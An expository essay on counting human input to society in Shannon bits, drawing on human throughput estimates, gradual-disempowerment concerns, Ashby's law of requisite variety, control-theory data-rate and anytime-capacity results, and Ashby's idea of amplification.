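# Counting Human Input to Society: Shannon Bits and Value-Relevant Information

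## Counting human input in bits

Human input to society is any human action that a larger system can take in and respond to, such as a vote, purchase, court filing, complaint, click or command to a machine. Economists and political scientists usually measure it in units specific to each system, such as money spent or ballots cast. Researchers can instead count it in bits, the unit of information theory, which the American mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948 with his paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Because the unit is the same for every kind of message, they could in principle add up what people feed into markets, governments and automated systems and see whether the total is growing or shrinking.

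A referendum with two options yields at most one bit, because the result shows only which option won. (The ballots hold up to one bit per voter, but a government acts on the result.) In an invented country of 50 million people, where each person taps a screen 200 times a day, each time picking one of two equally likely options, people generate 10 billion bits a day. Most of those taps determine only which video plays next, while the referendum may rewrite the constitution. Hardly anyone would accept that a day of taps has ten billion times as much influence as the referendum, as it would if bits measured influence.

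### Bits, entropy and noisy lines

A bit, or Shannon bit, is the information you gain by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Seeing how a fair coin landed gives you one bit. Less likely outcomes carry more information. *Interactive Inference* (2025), a paper on how people use computers, gives the general rule that an outcome x with probability P(x) carries −log₂ P(x) bits. An outcome with a probability of a half therefore carries one bit, a quarter two bits, and an eighth three bits.

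Entropy is the average number of bits needed to say which value an uncertain quantity took. If a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries only 0.15 bits because it is expected, while tails carries 3.32. Weighted by how often each occurs, the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per toss, less than half a fair coin's one bit. A long record of the bent coin's tosses, stored at one bit each, can therefore be compressed to under half its length. Likewise, a voter whose choice is predictable adds little to the count of human input.

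Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one quantity by observing another. Suppose a person answers yes or no, with equal probability, over a bad telephone line that turns one answer in ten into its opposite. Before the answer arrives, the listener has one bit of uncertainty. After hearing either answer, the listener is 90% sure of what the person said, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The call has therefore conveyed 0.53 bits about the person's answer.

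Losses like this one accumulate when information passes through several steps. *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* models an example in which a user intends one of four commands, a choice that carries 2 bits, and the electrical signal that scalp sensors pick up retains about 1.25 of them. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that no later step that works only from the signal can recover the missing 0.75 bits. The theorem also applies to a citizen's wish that goes through a pollster's questionnaire and then a civil servant's summary. A minister who has only the summary cannot learn more about the wish than the questionnaire captured.

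Channel capacity is the most bits per use that a channel can carry reliably, whatever the message means. The bad telephone line has a capacity of 0.53 bits per answer, and Shannon proved that coding over many uses can get arbitrarily close to that rate with almost no errors. In the simple call above, the line delivers 0.53 bits only if the speaker gives both answers equally often. If the speaker says yes nine times in ten, the same line delivers about 0.21 bits per answer. That lower figure is the realised information, the number of bits the input actually carried.

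None of these definitions refers to what a message means. Shannon left meaning out on purpose because he considered it irrelevant to the engineer's task of reproducing at one end of a line the message chosen at the other. A "yes" to a marriage proposal and a "yes" to sugar in tea each carry one bit if the person asking thought both answers equally likely. *Uncertainty of Reported Behavior Dynamics and Its Relationship to Socio-Political Ideologies* states that, for this reason, it is not obvious how to apply Shannon's measure to psychology unless one treats the brain as a biological device for processing information. It also names a few exceptions, including research on how rumours arise on social media.

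The American mathematician Warren Weaver addressed this omission in 1949, in an essay published with the book edition of Shannon's paper. To the problem of transmitting symbols accurately he added two others, which were whether the symbols convey the meaning the sender intended and whether that meaning changes the receiver's conduct as the sender wanted. He noted that any limit on accuracy also limits the other two, because lost symbols cannot convey meaning. A count of bits therefore sets an upper limit on influence, but Shannon's theory does not determine how far below that limit the meaning conveyed and the change in conduct fall.

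### Why anyone wants the count

The practical reason for counting human input is a worry that people are losing influence over the institutions around them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to run. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI systems take over the work, institutions will need people less and face less pressure to serve them. This could happen even if no machine seizes power and each one does what its owner asks.

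Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response, one of which is measurement, and they list many candidate measures. For the economy, they suggest AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. For culture, they suggest the proportion of widely consumed content created mainly by humans. For the state, they suggest the complexity of legislation, as a stand-in for whether people can understand it, and how well democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. They concede that many of these systems have no outside reference point to judge them against.

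None of these measures is in bits, and no two share a unit, so a fraction of corporate decisions can't be added to an index of how hard statutes are to read. Bits would provide a common unit, and people have begun to use them for at least one part of the problem. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for people who work with AI agents, rates each exchange between person and machine by its information density, which it defines as the useful information transferred, in bits, divided by the hours the exchange took. It puts the maximum rate at which a person can give an agent information by speech at about 20 bits per second.

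### Ten bits per second

Psychologists began measuring human performance in bits within a few years of Shannon's paper. According to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Hick found in 1952 that reaction time grows linearly with the logarithm of the number of options, which implies that people take in information at a constant rate. Fitts then expressed the difficulty of reaching a target in bits, divided that by the time the movement took, and also found a fairly constant rate.

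Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, gathered most of a century of such measurements and concluded that a person's throughput is about 10 bits per second. They count the different actions a person could carry out in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task, and convert that number to bits.

Their main example is a typist who copies a handwritten manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second at five characters a word. Shannon estimated in 1951 that each character of English carries only about one bit, because the text is so predictable, compared with about five bits if every key were equally likely. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. Typists do seem to depend on this predictability, since their speed drops steeply when they have to type random characters. The calculation leaves out yawns and how hard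 the typist strikes each key, because neither changes the text. In *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, Meister explained the result another way: in the next second the typist could produce any of roughly 1,000 different strings of letters, which is close to 2¹⁰.

Other activities in Zheng and Meister's survey come out as follows.

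| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Tetris, at a high rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Professional StarCraft, a strategy video game | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
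| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

"Ten" is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, with a tenfold spread around it. Some of the spread comes from how researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) compares two estimates for speech. Coupé and colleagues measure information at the level of sounds and get 39 bits per second, while Bergey and DeDeo measure it at the level of words and get 13. A researcher estimating how much a population contributes to public debate would get an answer three times as large at the level of sounds as at the level of words.

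People take in information about as slowly as they act on it, so slow fingers and tongues don't explain the low figure. Zheng and Meister support this with tasks that separate the two. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and the champion Tommy Cherry inspected one for about 5.5 seconds before he put on the blindfold, which is about 12 bits per second. A pack of cards has about 2²²⁶ orders, and the record holder for memorising one needed 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. Perception is slow only compared with the senses, since the light-sensitive cells of a single eye can pass on about 1.6 billion bits per second.

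Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He told the newspaper, though, that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. He and J. Andrew Pruszynski published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, in *Nature Neuroscience* the next year. The objection matters little for measuring social influence, because the corrections that keep someone upright seldom affect markets or governments.

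Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the existing estimates all come from people acting through a natural body on a fixed task. Jiang notes that plans or meanings might form in the mind faster than these estimates suggest, and considers their speed an open empirical question. The answer matters for whether brain implants could let people say more to machines, but much less for counting what people say to them now.

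A more serious problem is that the count covers only fixed tasks. Zheng and Meister need a criterion for correct performance to tell signal from noise, so they leave out activities such as dancing, where throughput would be hard to define. Every activity in their table has a goal that the person accepts at the outset. A typist, for example, transmits ten bits per second, all of which come from the manuscript's author. Two people typing out a petition and its rebuttal would score the same, whatever either of them believed.

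### Four hundred gigabits

*Biological humans collectively exert at most 400 gigabits/s* (benwr, 2025), a LessWrong post, extends the estimate from one person to the whole species. The argument starts with a single agent that makes one binary choice per second. However clever the agent is, each choice can at best pick the better half of the possible worlds, so the agent narrows the possibilities by at most a factor of two each second. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, a related idea is called empowerment. The post multiplies the highest estimates of human throughput, about 50 bits per second, by 8 billion people and concludes that humanity has at most 400 billion bits per second of control over the world.

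The New York Times puts the download speed of a typical American home at about 262 million bits per second. At that speed, about 1,500 homes could receive all of humanity's output by benwr's estimate. At the more common estimate of 10 bits per second per person, about 300 homes would be enough.

The figure is a generous upper bound. It assumes that everyone is awake and working at the limit of perception around the clock. It also assumes, as benwr makes explicit, that all 8 billion people choose independently of one another and act together as one rational agent. Correlation lowers the total, because the joint entropy of choices that depend on one another is less than the sum of their separate entropies. If a million people all click on a story whenever any one of them does, their clicks together carry at most one bit.

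A reader of the post questioned whether 400 gigabits per second is small. At that rate, humanity can select one of 2 to the power of 400 billion possibilities every second, and that number is about 120 billion digits long. The reader asked what important task would need more. The question is fair, but the post doesn't answer it because its calculation doesn't refer to any task.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, found a flaw at the start of the argument. He imagined someone programming a superintelligent machine to do whatever the person who pressed its "go" button would consider best, and then pressing the button. The press is a single binary choice, or one bit, but the machine then steers the world as that person would wish, narrowing the possibilities by far more than half. If only one in a trillion of the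 worlds that could have happened without the machine would be as good as the one it brings about, the outcome reflects about 40 bits of selection in the presser's favour, though the presser supplied only one.

benwr accepted the point and added a note that the opening paragraph was "at least" not quite right, since a finite amount of information can set going an agent that takes unbounded actions on someone's behalf. What remains standing is the multiplication. Some 400 billion bits per second still bounds what people can deliberately emit, if 50 bits per second bounds each of them. It no longer bounds how much of the future goes the way they want, because a machine or an institution can add selection of its own, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called amplification.

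Soares's machine needs to find out what the presser wants, and one bit cannot contain that. The rest of the information has to come from the programmer, from watching the presser, or from what people have already written. A defender of counting could therefore reply that the machine still receives bits about human wishes, and that benwr's sum leaves them out. That seems right, but it gives up the idea that one can measure influence by counting what people deliberately send.

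*Information throughput of biological humans and frontier LLMs*, a companion post on the same forum, estimates humanity's maximum output at roughly 500 gigabits per second, 5,000 times its estimate of roughly 100 megabits per second for the leading language models. The model estimate comes from an undated snapshot of about 10 million tokens (fragments of text) per second. The comparison settles little because the human figure is what everyone could produce at full capacity, while the model figure is based on text that models did produce. The post also warns that both figures are upper bounds and that there is little reason to compare them.

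### Capacity, wants and outcomes

These counts mix three separate questions. The first is about capacity, or how many bits could pass from people into a system. For deliberate acts, the estimates above suggest roughly ten to a few tens of bits per second per person. Better equipment can raise other measures without raising this rate. For brain implants, Jiang distinguishes what the electrodes can record, which neural states a decoder can tell apart, and what the user selects and confirms as their own expression. More electrodes record more, but the pace at which a person forms and confirms choices may rise much more slowly.

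Value-relevant information is the part of the input that reflects what the person wants and could change what the receiving system does. Mutual information between the input and the person's wishes is the natural tool for measuring it. If someone taps "accept" on every privacy notice whatever they think about tracking, the tap carries no information about their opinion, though it uses the channel and leaves a record. *Leverage Laws* runs into the same difficulty with the word "useful" in its definition. It calls that word "load-bearing" but postpones the formal treatment of which bits are relevant to the task, and much of the significance of a count in bits depends on that treatment.

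Whether the outcome follows the input is a question about control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to choose goals that one could plausibly reach and that are not certain to come about anyway, and then to reach them reliably. A government that ignores a yes-or-no referendum has received one bit about what the voters want, but they don't get it. If the government had already decided to do what the voters then chose, they get what they want, but the vote makes no difference. The paper also lists what a system needs to reach a goal reliably. One requirement is a range of responses wide enough to deal with whatever gets in the way, which control theorists can express in bits.

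## What control theory says about the bits a controller needs

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to hold a system at a target while outside events push it away, as a thermostat does for a room and an autopilot for an aircraft. It supplies the best argument for counting bits, because control theorists have proved that a controller that receives too few bits must fail, however well it is designed. They have also found that control can fail even over a channel that carries more than enough bits by Shannon's measure.

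### The law of requisite variety

Ashby published his law of requisite variety in 1956. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), calls it perhaps the field's most famous principle and, to some, its only successful one. Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of different states something can take, or the logarithm of that number, measured in bits.

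Suppose a caretaker wants to keep a hall at 20 °C. Each morning the caretaker learns which of four kinds of weather is coming and then picks a heating setting. The table gives the hall's temperature for each combination of weather and heating setting.

| Weather | Off | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| Cool | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Cold | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
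| Freezing | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

With all four settings, the caretaker can keep the hall at 20 degrees every day. If the heating has only Off and Low, the hall will have at least two temperatures over the four kinds of weather, whatever the caretaker does. All the entries in a column differ, so each setting gives any given temperature in only one kind of weather. Two settings can therefore give the same temperature in at most two kinds of weather, and four kinds need at least two temperatures. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. The weather has 2 bits of variety and the two settings have 1, so at least 2 − 1 = 1 bit of the weather's variety remains in the hall's temperature.

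Extra settings help only if the caretaker knows when to use them. A forecast that only separates mild or cool days from cold or freezing ones carries one bit, and with that forecast even four settings leave at least two temperatures. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958) links the law to a theorem of Shannon's, which says that the number of bits a correction channel carries limits how much noise it can remove from a message.

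Ashby applied this to people. He imagined a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to the general, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours in a code that carries 2 bits per letter. That comes to 576,000 bits a day, under 6% of the 10 million that the enemy can generate. The general can dictate 500 bits of orders a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits. (This is about 8 bits per second, close to Zheng and Meister's estimate of human throughput.) Neither channel has enough capacity for complete regulation. Ashby also concluded that Hitler's control over Germany, considered purely as regulation, amounted to the capacity of one man, though he added that the future would have to test this.

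Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that the law of requisite variety is a tautology of limited scope, and that designers who mistake it for an empirical truth may miss good options. Ashby had already conceded part of this, writing that the law does not depend on experiment because it concerns only which arrangements are possible in a table.

The more important limit is that the proof requires every entry in a column to differ, and often they don't. If the hall has walls so thick that mild and cool days feel the same inside, and cold and freezing days do too, two settings are enough to keep the temperature constant. Ashby added a term for such cases. If k disturbances produce the same outcome under a fixed response, the minimum falls by log₂ k bits. Here k is 2, so the minimum falls by one bit. The general may also need fewer bits than calculated, because many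 different manoeuvres could pose the same threat.

Under the law, only the number of outcomes matters, not which ones they are. With only Off and Low, the caretaker can limit the hall to two temperatures by choosing Off on mild and cold days and Low on cool and freezing days. The hall is then 20 degrees on mild and cool days and 10 on cold and freezing days. Choosing Low on cold days as well raises the temperature on those days to 15 degrees. This counts as worse regulation because there are now three temperatures instead of two, but people in the hall would not object to the extra warmth.

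### What one bit of feedback can remove

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a similar limit in terms of entropy, which takes account of how likely each state is. They compared two ways of controlling a system. An open-loop controller acts without observing the system, while a closed-loop or feedback controller observes it first. Their bound is

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

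where ΔH is the entropy that the controller removes, ΔH(open) is the most that any open-loop controller could remove, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C. Each bit that a controller gathers lets it remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what it could have removed blind.

Their simplest example is a system with two states and a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. A set of railway points that is equally likely to lead to the main line or to a siding is such a system, and the signaller starts with one bit of uncertainty about it. A signaller who can't see the points can't reduce that uncertainty by switching them, because they are still equally likely to lead either way. A signaller with a reliable indicator switches them only when they lead to the siding, so they always end up leading to the main line and no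 uncertainty remains. If the indicator is wrong one time in ten, it supplies 0.53 bits, like the bad telephone line described earlier. The points then end up leading to the main line nine times in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the signaller has again removed exactly as much as the bound allows.

The signaller needs information only because both available actions preserve uncertainty. A spring that pushed the points to the main line from either position would remove the whole bit without any observation. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* classifies actions by this property. Actions that send different states to different states, like switching, conserve entropy. Actions that send several states to the same one, like the spring's, can reduce it, and actions with uncertain results, like those of a faulty motor, can add to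 it. Similarly, an official who rejects every application makes the result perfectly predictable without reading any of them.

The bound concerns how far uncertainty shrinks, regardless of whether anybody wanted the result. A saboteur who reads the same indicator and sends every train into the siding also removes exactly one bit. Touchette and Lloyd treat the ability to limit a system's entropy as a prerequisite for controlling it, but write that control takes more than that. Measuring human influence by the entropy that people remove from events would therefore give the signaller and the saboteur the same score.

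Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, explain that when a controller observes and acts many times, the information it uses at each step reduces entropy only to the extent that it is new, given all the controller's earlier actions. A second indicator wired to the same sensor as the first removes no more entropy. Likewise, a minister learns no more from ten newspapers that print the same opinion poll than from one.

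Performance doesn't always rise in proportion to information either. Cao and Feito describe feedback ratchets, devices that turn the random jostling of tiny particles into a steady drift by switching a force field on and off at the right moments. If the controller gets I bits per measurement, the maximum speed that feedback can add to the drift is proportional to the square root of I, while the maximum power output it can add is proportional to I. Four times the information therefore doubles the limit on extra speed and quadruples the limit on extra power, so the value of a bit depends on whether the experimenter cares about speed or power.

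### How many bits an unstable system needs

Some systems drift away from their target faster the further they have drifted, so a controller must keep gathering information even to stop them from drifting further. Touchette and Lloyd show this for chaotic systems. If every action available to the controller at least doubles a small range of possible states, the controller must learn at least one bit per step to stop the range from growing.

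Control theorists have worked out the requirement in detail for a simpler system, whose state is a single number x that should stay close to zero. At each step

next x = λx + u + w

where λ is the growth factor, u is the controller's push and w is a disturbance that nobody can predict but that never exceeds a fixed size. If λ is 3/2 and nobody intervenes, a deviation of 1 grows to 1.5, then 2.25, and reaches about 58 after ten steps. A sensor measures x and sends a message to the controller at each step, and the designer needs to know how many bits the message must carry.

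The controller needs more than log₂ λ bits per step, a result known as the data-rate theorem. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies in a range of width L. After one step the range is λL wide, plus whatever the disturbance adds. With R bits, the controller can learn which of 2^R equal slices of the range x is in, which cuts the width to λL/2^R plus the disturbance. If 2^R is smaller than λ, the range widens at every step, and no choice of u can prevent it. For a system with several unstable parts, the required rate is the sum of the logarithms of their growth factors.

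The size of the system doesn't appear in this formula. A deviation in trillions of pounds needs no more bits than one in grams, provided both grow by half at each step. Larger disturbances widen the range in which the controller can hold x but don't raise the minimum rate. If λ is below 1, the system drifts back towards its target, and x stays within limits even if the controller receives no information.

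Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, give an example in which x is multiplied by λ = 3/2 at each step, so log₂ λ is 0.585. A disturbance between −1/2 and 1/2 is then added, and the channel delivers exactly one bit per step without errors. The sensor uses the bit to report whether x is above zero. If it is, the controller subtracts 3/2, and otherwise it adds 3/2. If x is between 0 and 2, multiplying by 3/2 puts it between 0 and 3, the disturbance extends the range to between −0.5 and 3.5, and subtracting 3/2 brings it to between −2 and 2. The same argument works for negative x, so a system that starts at zero always stays between −2 and 2, even though the controller never learns how far x is from zero.

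The same scheme works for other growth factors if the controller adjusts the size of its push. With the same disturbances, it can guarantee the following ranges.

| Growth factor λ | Minimum bits per step | Range held with one clean bit per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.14 | −1.1 to 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.585 | −2 to 2 |
| 1.9 | 0.93 | −10 to 10 |
| 2 | 1 | none |

As the growth factor approaches 2, the guaranteed range widens sharply, and at 2 it has no limit. A controller with barely enough bits may therefore keep a system from growing without limit but still allow swings that the people who depend on it would find intolerable.

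The minimum also assumes that the controller knows nothing about the disturbance except its maximum size. Sahai and Mitter mention an exception in which λ is 4 and the disturbance is always exactly 1 or −1. The formula gives 2 bits per step, but one is enough, because the controller can calculate everything except which of the two disturbances occurred. Knowledge a controller has in advance can thus replace bits it would otherwise have to receive. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, proved that, under broad conditions, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. The builder puts that model into the regulator beforehand, so a count of the bits that arrive while it is running leaves the model out.

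### An infinite capacity that is not enough

Engineers can therefore tell whether an error-free channel is enough to stabilize the system by comparing its capacity with log₂ λ. Sahai and Mitter showed that this comparison fails for noisy channels. They kept the same system, with λ = 3/2, but replaced the one-bit channel with one that carries a real number at each step and loses half of its messages at random. A real number has infinitely many digits and can hold any number of bits, so this channel's Shannon capacity is infinite.

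In the best strategy, the sensor sends x itself. When a message arrives, the controller cancels x completely, so only the latest disturbance remains. Otherwise, the controller has nothing to act on and waits for the next message.

Runs of losses make the variance grow without limit over time. Ten losses in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024, but in that time an old disturbance grows about 58-fold, and its square, which matters for the variance, grows about 3,325-fold. The probability times the growth of the square is about 3.2. For twenty losses in a row the product is about 10.5, because each further loss multiplies it by 1/2 × (3/2)², or 9/8. Since 9/8 is greater than 1, longer and rarer runs add more and more to the variance.

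The variance diverges whenever the probability of loss times λ² exceeds 1. For λ = 3/2 this happens if the channel loses more than four messages in nine, and for λ = 2 if it loses more than one in four. Putting more information into each message does not change these thresholds.

The average size of the deviation, by contrast, stays within limits, because each further loss multiplies its contribution by 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4. Whether the channel is good enough therefore depends on how much worse a large deviation is than a small one. A channel that loses half its messages is good enough if harm grows in proportion to the deviation, but not if harm grows with the square. An engineer can't learn which is true by measuring the channel, because the harm depends on what the people affected stand to lose.

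Shannon also defined a stricter quantity, zero-error capacity, which allows no mistakes once the receiver has waited long enough. It is zero for the lossy channel because a long run of losses is always possible. A designer who relied on it would therefore reject a channel that does keep the average deviation bounded. Sahai and Mitter conclude that ordinary capacity is too optimistic for control and zero-error capacity is too pessimistic.

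The difficulty arises only for someone who acts on the messages. Sahai and Mitter add a bystander who watches x through a channel that also loses half its messages, while a controller with a clean channel keeps the system stable. The bystander takes each message that arrives as the value of x and guesses zero when none arrives. The average squared error of these guesses never exceeds half the average square of x, because a wrong guess doesn't affect what x does next. A controller's wrong guess leads to a wrong push, which the system then magnifies. Similarly, a newspaper could report inflation tolerably well from figures too incomplete for a central bank to use in controlling it.

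### Anytime capacity

Shannon's capacity is the right measure when the receiver can wait. Engineers get close to it by spreading each message over a long block of signals, and the receiver can't be sure of any part until most of the block has arrived. That delay doesn't matter to someone downloading a film, but for a controller, each step of delay multiplies the deviation by λ. With λ = 3/2, a deviation of 1 that goes unnoticed for five steps grows to 7.6. A bit revealing the deviation counts the same towards the channel's rate whenever it arrives, but the later it arrives, the larger the deviation the controller has to undo and the more damage the system has already suffered.

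Sahai and Mitter's alternative, anytime capacity, takes delay into account. The receiver keeps an estimate of every bit sent so far and revises the estimates as more signals arrive. The anytime capacity at reliability α is the highest rate, in bits per step, at which the probability of any remaining error among the bits sent at least d steps ago falls at least as fast as 2^(−αd), up to a constant factor. It is called "anytime" because the receiver's estimates can be read at any moment, with errors in a given bit becoming less likely the longer one waits. For any α, it lies between zero-error capacity and Shannon's capacity.

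Sahai and Mitter proved that to keep the average of |x|^η within limits, a channel needs an anytime capacity of at least log₂ λ at reliability η log₂ λ. This average is the mean absolute deviation when η is 1 and the mean square when η is 2. They also proved that a channel slightly better than this is enough, whether or not the sensor can see which messages got through.

Their theorem explains why the infinite channel fails. When half of all messages are lost, the probability of d losses in a row is 2^(−d), and no code can make the probability of error fall faster than that. The channel's anytime capacity is therefore infinite for α up to 1 and zero for α above 1. With λ = 3/2, keeping the average deviation bounded requires an α of 0.585, which the channel supports, but keeping the variance bounded requires an α of 1.17, which is above the limit.

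In the second part of their paper, Sahai and Mitter show that bits sent over the same channel can need different treatment. In their example, two independent systems share a channel. One grows by about 27% per step and the other by about 3.5%, and together they need about 0.39 bits per step. The channel carries one bit at a time and loses 40% of them, so its Shannon capacity is 0.6 bits per step, more than the systems need. The goal is to keep the average cube of the deviation within limits, which gives heavy weight to rare large swings. If all the bits wait in a single queue and each is resent until it arrives, every bit has to meet the reliability that the faster system requires. At that reliability the channel can carry only about 0.38 bits per step, which is too few. The same channel is sufficient if the bits about the faster system go to the front of the queue. Sahai and Mitter conclude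 that "no single number can adequately summarize the channel".

### From machines to societies

Some of these lessons also apply to societies because they depend on growth and delay, which are not unique to machines. If cases of a disease double every week, a health ministry that reacts four weeks late faces sixteen times as many cases. A public inquiry's report may contain a million times as many bits as a phone call on the first day, but the call could have done more good.

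The need for reliability also applies to human input, probably more strongly. Sahai and Mitter's channel loses each message independently, whereas failures in people's channels to institutions tend to come together and at the worst moments. A complaints line that answers 95% of calls over the year may answer almost none in the week of a scandal. An annual average hides these long gaps, which let problems grow.

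The bits a controller needs depend on how unstable the system is, so a total like benwr's 400 gigabits per second can't show on its own whether people are in control. Suppose a country has a thousand separate problems, each of which would double every day if nobody attended to it. By the data-rate theorem, controllers need a little more than 1,000 bits a day to contain them all, and a typist at ten bits per second produces that many in under two minutes. This calculation ignores delay and lost messages, and real controllers would want a wide margin, but it suggests that people are unlikely to lose control for lack of raw capacity. They are more likely to lose it because the systems they control speed up. If a market starts to move ten times as fast because machines do the trading, and each step is as unstable as before, its controllers need ten times as many bits per hour. Human input could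 therefore hold steady while people lost control, or fall without harm in an institution that had become more stable.

The linear equation for x transfers less easily to society, because λ in that equation is the same for small and large deviations. A bank run slows when there is little money left to withdraw, and a protest movement may stay small for years and then grow in a week, so neither has a single growth factor. Touchette and Lloyd's bound also holds for nonlinear systems, but getting a minimum rate from it requires a description of what each available action does.

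The theory also assumes that the controller knows how the system behaves and that nobody deliberately distorts the sensor's readings. In Sahai and Mitter's basic case the sensor measures x exactly, and their extension allows an error of limited size. Governments work from statistics that they later revise, and many of the figures come from firms and taxpayers who have an interest in how the government responds.

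The equation also puts no limit on how hard the controller can push. Suppose that λ is 3/2, that there are no disturbances, and that the controller can push by at most 1.5. Once x passes 3, growth adds more at each step than the controller can take away, so the controller cannot bring x back even with perfect information. A regulator is in much the same position if the largest fine it can impose is smaller than the profit from breaking the rules.

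For human influence, the most important assumption is that everyone agrees on the target. In the equation the target is zero, and all the bits the theorem requires describe where x is rather than where anyone would like it to be. Thermometers could supply all of these bits, and a controller that never heard from the public could hold a target that most people hated. If half the people in the caretaker's hall want 17 degrees and the other half want 23, a better forecast won't settle the disagreement. Ashby took the goal as given when he worked out what a regulator needs. He treated choosing the goal as a separate and much smaller act of selection, which a machine could then amplify.

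## How a small input can govern a large system

A person sets a thermostat once, and it then switches the boiler on and off all winter. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, used cases like this to explain how people can bring about far more regulation than they could carry out themselves. He called this amplification. It works because other people, or the surroundings, supply the rest of the regulation.

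### Ashby's amplifier

An amplifier, in Ashby's general sense, is a device that gives out a lot of something when it receives a little. Most amplifiers do this by controlling a reservoir. When a crane driver lifts a locomotive, the lifting energy comes from coal, and the driver's effort in moving the handle goes entirely into the switchgear. Ashby compared the driver to a boy who can lift heavy weights because his father is willing to lift them for him. He accepted both the designer's view that the crane creates no energy and the user's view that all that matters is whether it can unload the ship.

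Ashby applied the same reasoning to selection, which he measured in bits. By selection he meant narrowing many possibilities down to a few. Under the law of requisite variety, a regulator cannot control more than its own capacity allows, much as a crane cannot lift more than its power supply allows under the conservation of energy. Neither law prevents a second source from adding capacity or power.

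In Ashby's plainest example, a man owns electrical equipment that is disturbed by hundreds of voltage fluctuations every second, far too many to correct by hand. He has a manufacturer's catalogue with three items: a television set, a voltage stabiliser and a frequency changer. Ordering the stabiliser is a choice of one from three, which takes 1.58 bits, and the stabiliser then corrects every fluctuation for a year. Ashby expected readers to dismiss this example because the man depends so blatantly on the manufacturer, and he replied that the crane driver depends just as blatantly on the power supply.

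For a less extreme case he took a water bath, a tank that a laboratory keeps at a steady temperature. The bath needs correcting 100 times a day, and each correction is a choice between warming and cooling, or one bit, which comes to 36,500 bits a year. If the owner can make a thermostat using, say, 1,000 bits to select the right parts and connect them properly, the thermostat will make all 36,500 choices, a gain of about 36-fold.

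The 1,000 bits are an assumption, and the gain depends on how long the thermostat runs. After ten days it has made 1,000 corrections, a gain of only 1, but after ten years the gain is 365-fold. The input alone is therefore not enough to calculate the gain.

The owner could have supplied the 36,500 bits. At ten bits per second, Zheng and Meister's estimate of human throughput, they would take one person about an hour over the whole year. But the owner would have to supply them in 100 tiny pieces a day, at times that depend on the bath. Ashby says only that the owner would find this inconvenient.

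A thermostat can replace the owner in controlling a bath's temperature because the disturbances repeat. Ashby supposed that three things can happen to the bath: a draught cools it, sunshine warms it, or someone puts a cold object in. Each has one right response. A year with 400 such events can unfold in 3⁴⁰⁰ ways, so listing the right responses in order takes about 634 bits. But there are only 27 ways of pairing the three disturbances with three responses, so choosing the right rule takes 4.75 bits, however many events occur. Ashby contrasted this with an observatory preparing for a supernova. Its director is unlikely to see a second one, so a rule for handling it would probably save nothing. Standing instructions to an institution save the most effort on routine cases and the least in a new kind of crisis.

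Ashby's third example has twenty men who must keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. If they work the controls by hand they may fail, but if they become mechanics and look after air conditioners they may succeed. Some of the selection that the mechanics don't supply comes from the people who designed and made the conditioners. The rest comes from the rooms, because each conditioner senses the temperature directly and that information never passes through a mechanic. Ashby added that a doctor who keeps the mechanics fit for work could claim to regulate the rooms too. Anyone who wants to credit an outcome to a single input therefore has to decide how far back to trace the contributions.

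### Who supplies the rest

Ashby pointed out that when several sources contribute to a selection, the total can't exceed the sum of the separate selections, measured in bits. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, so someone who has made a 2-bit choice and then a 3-bit choice still needs 0.7 bits more.

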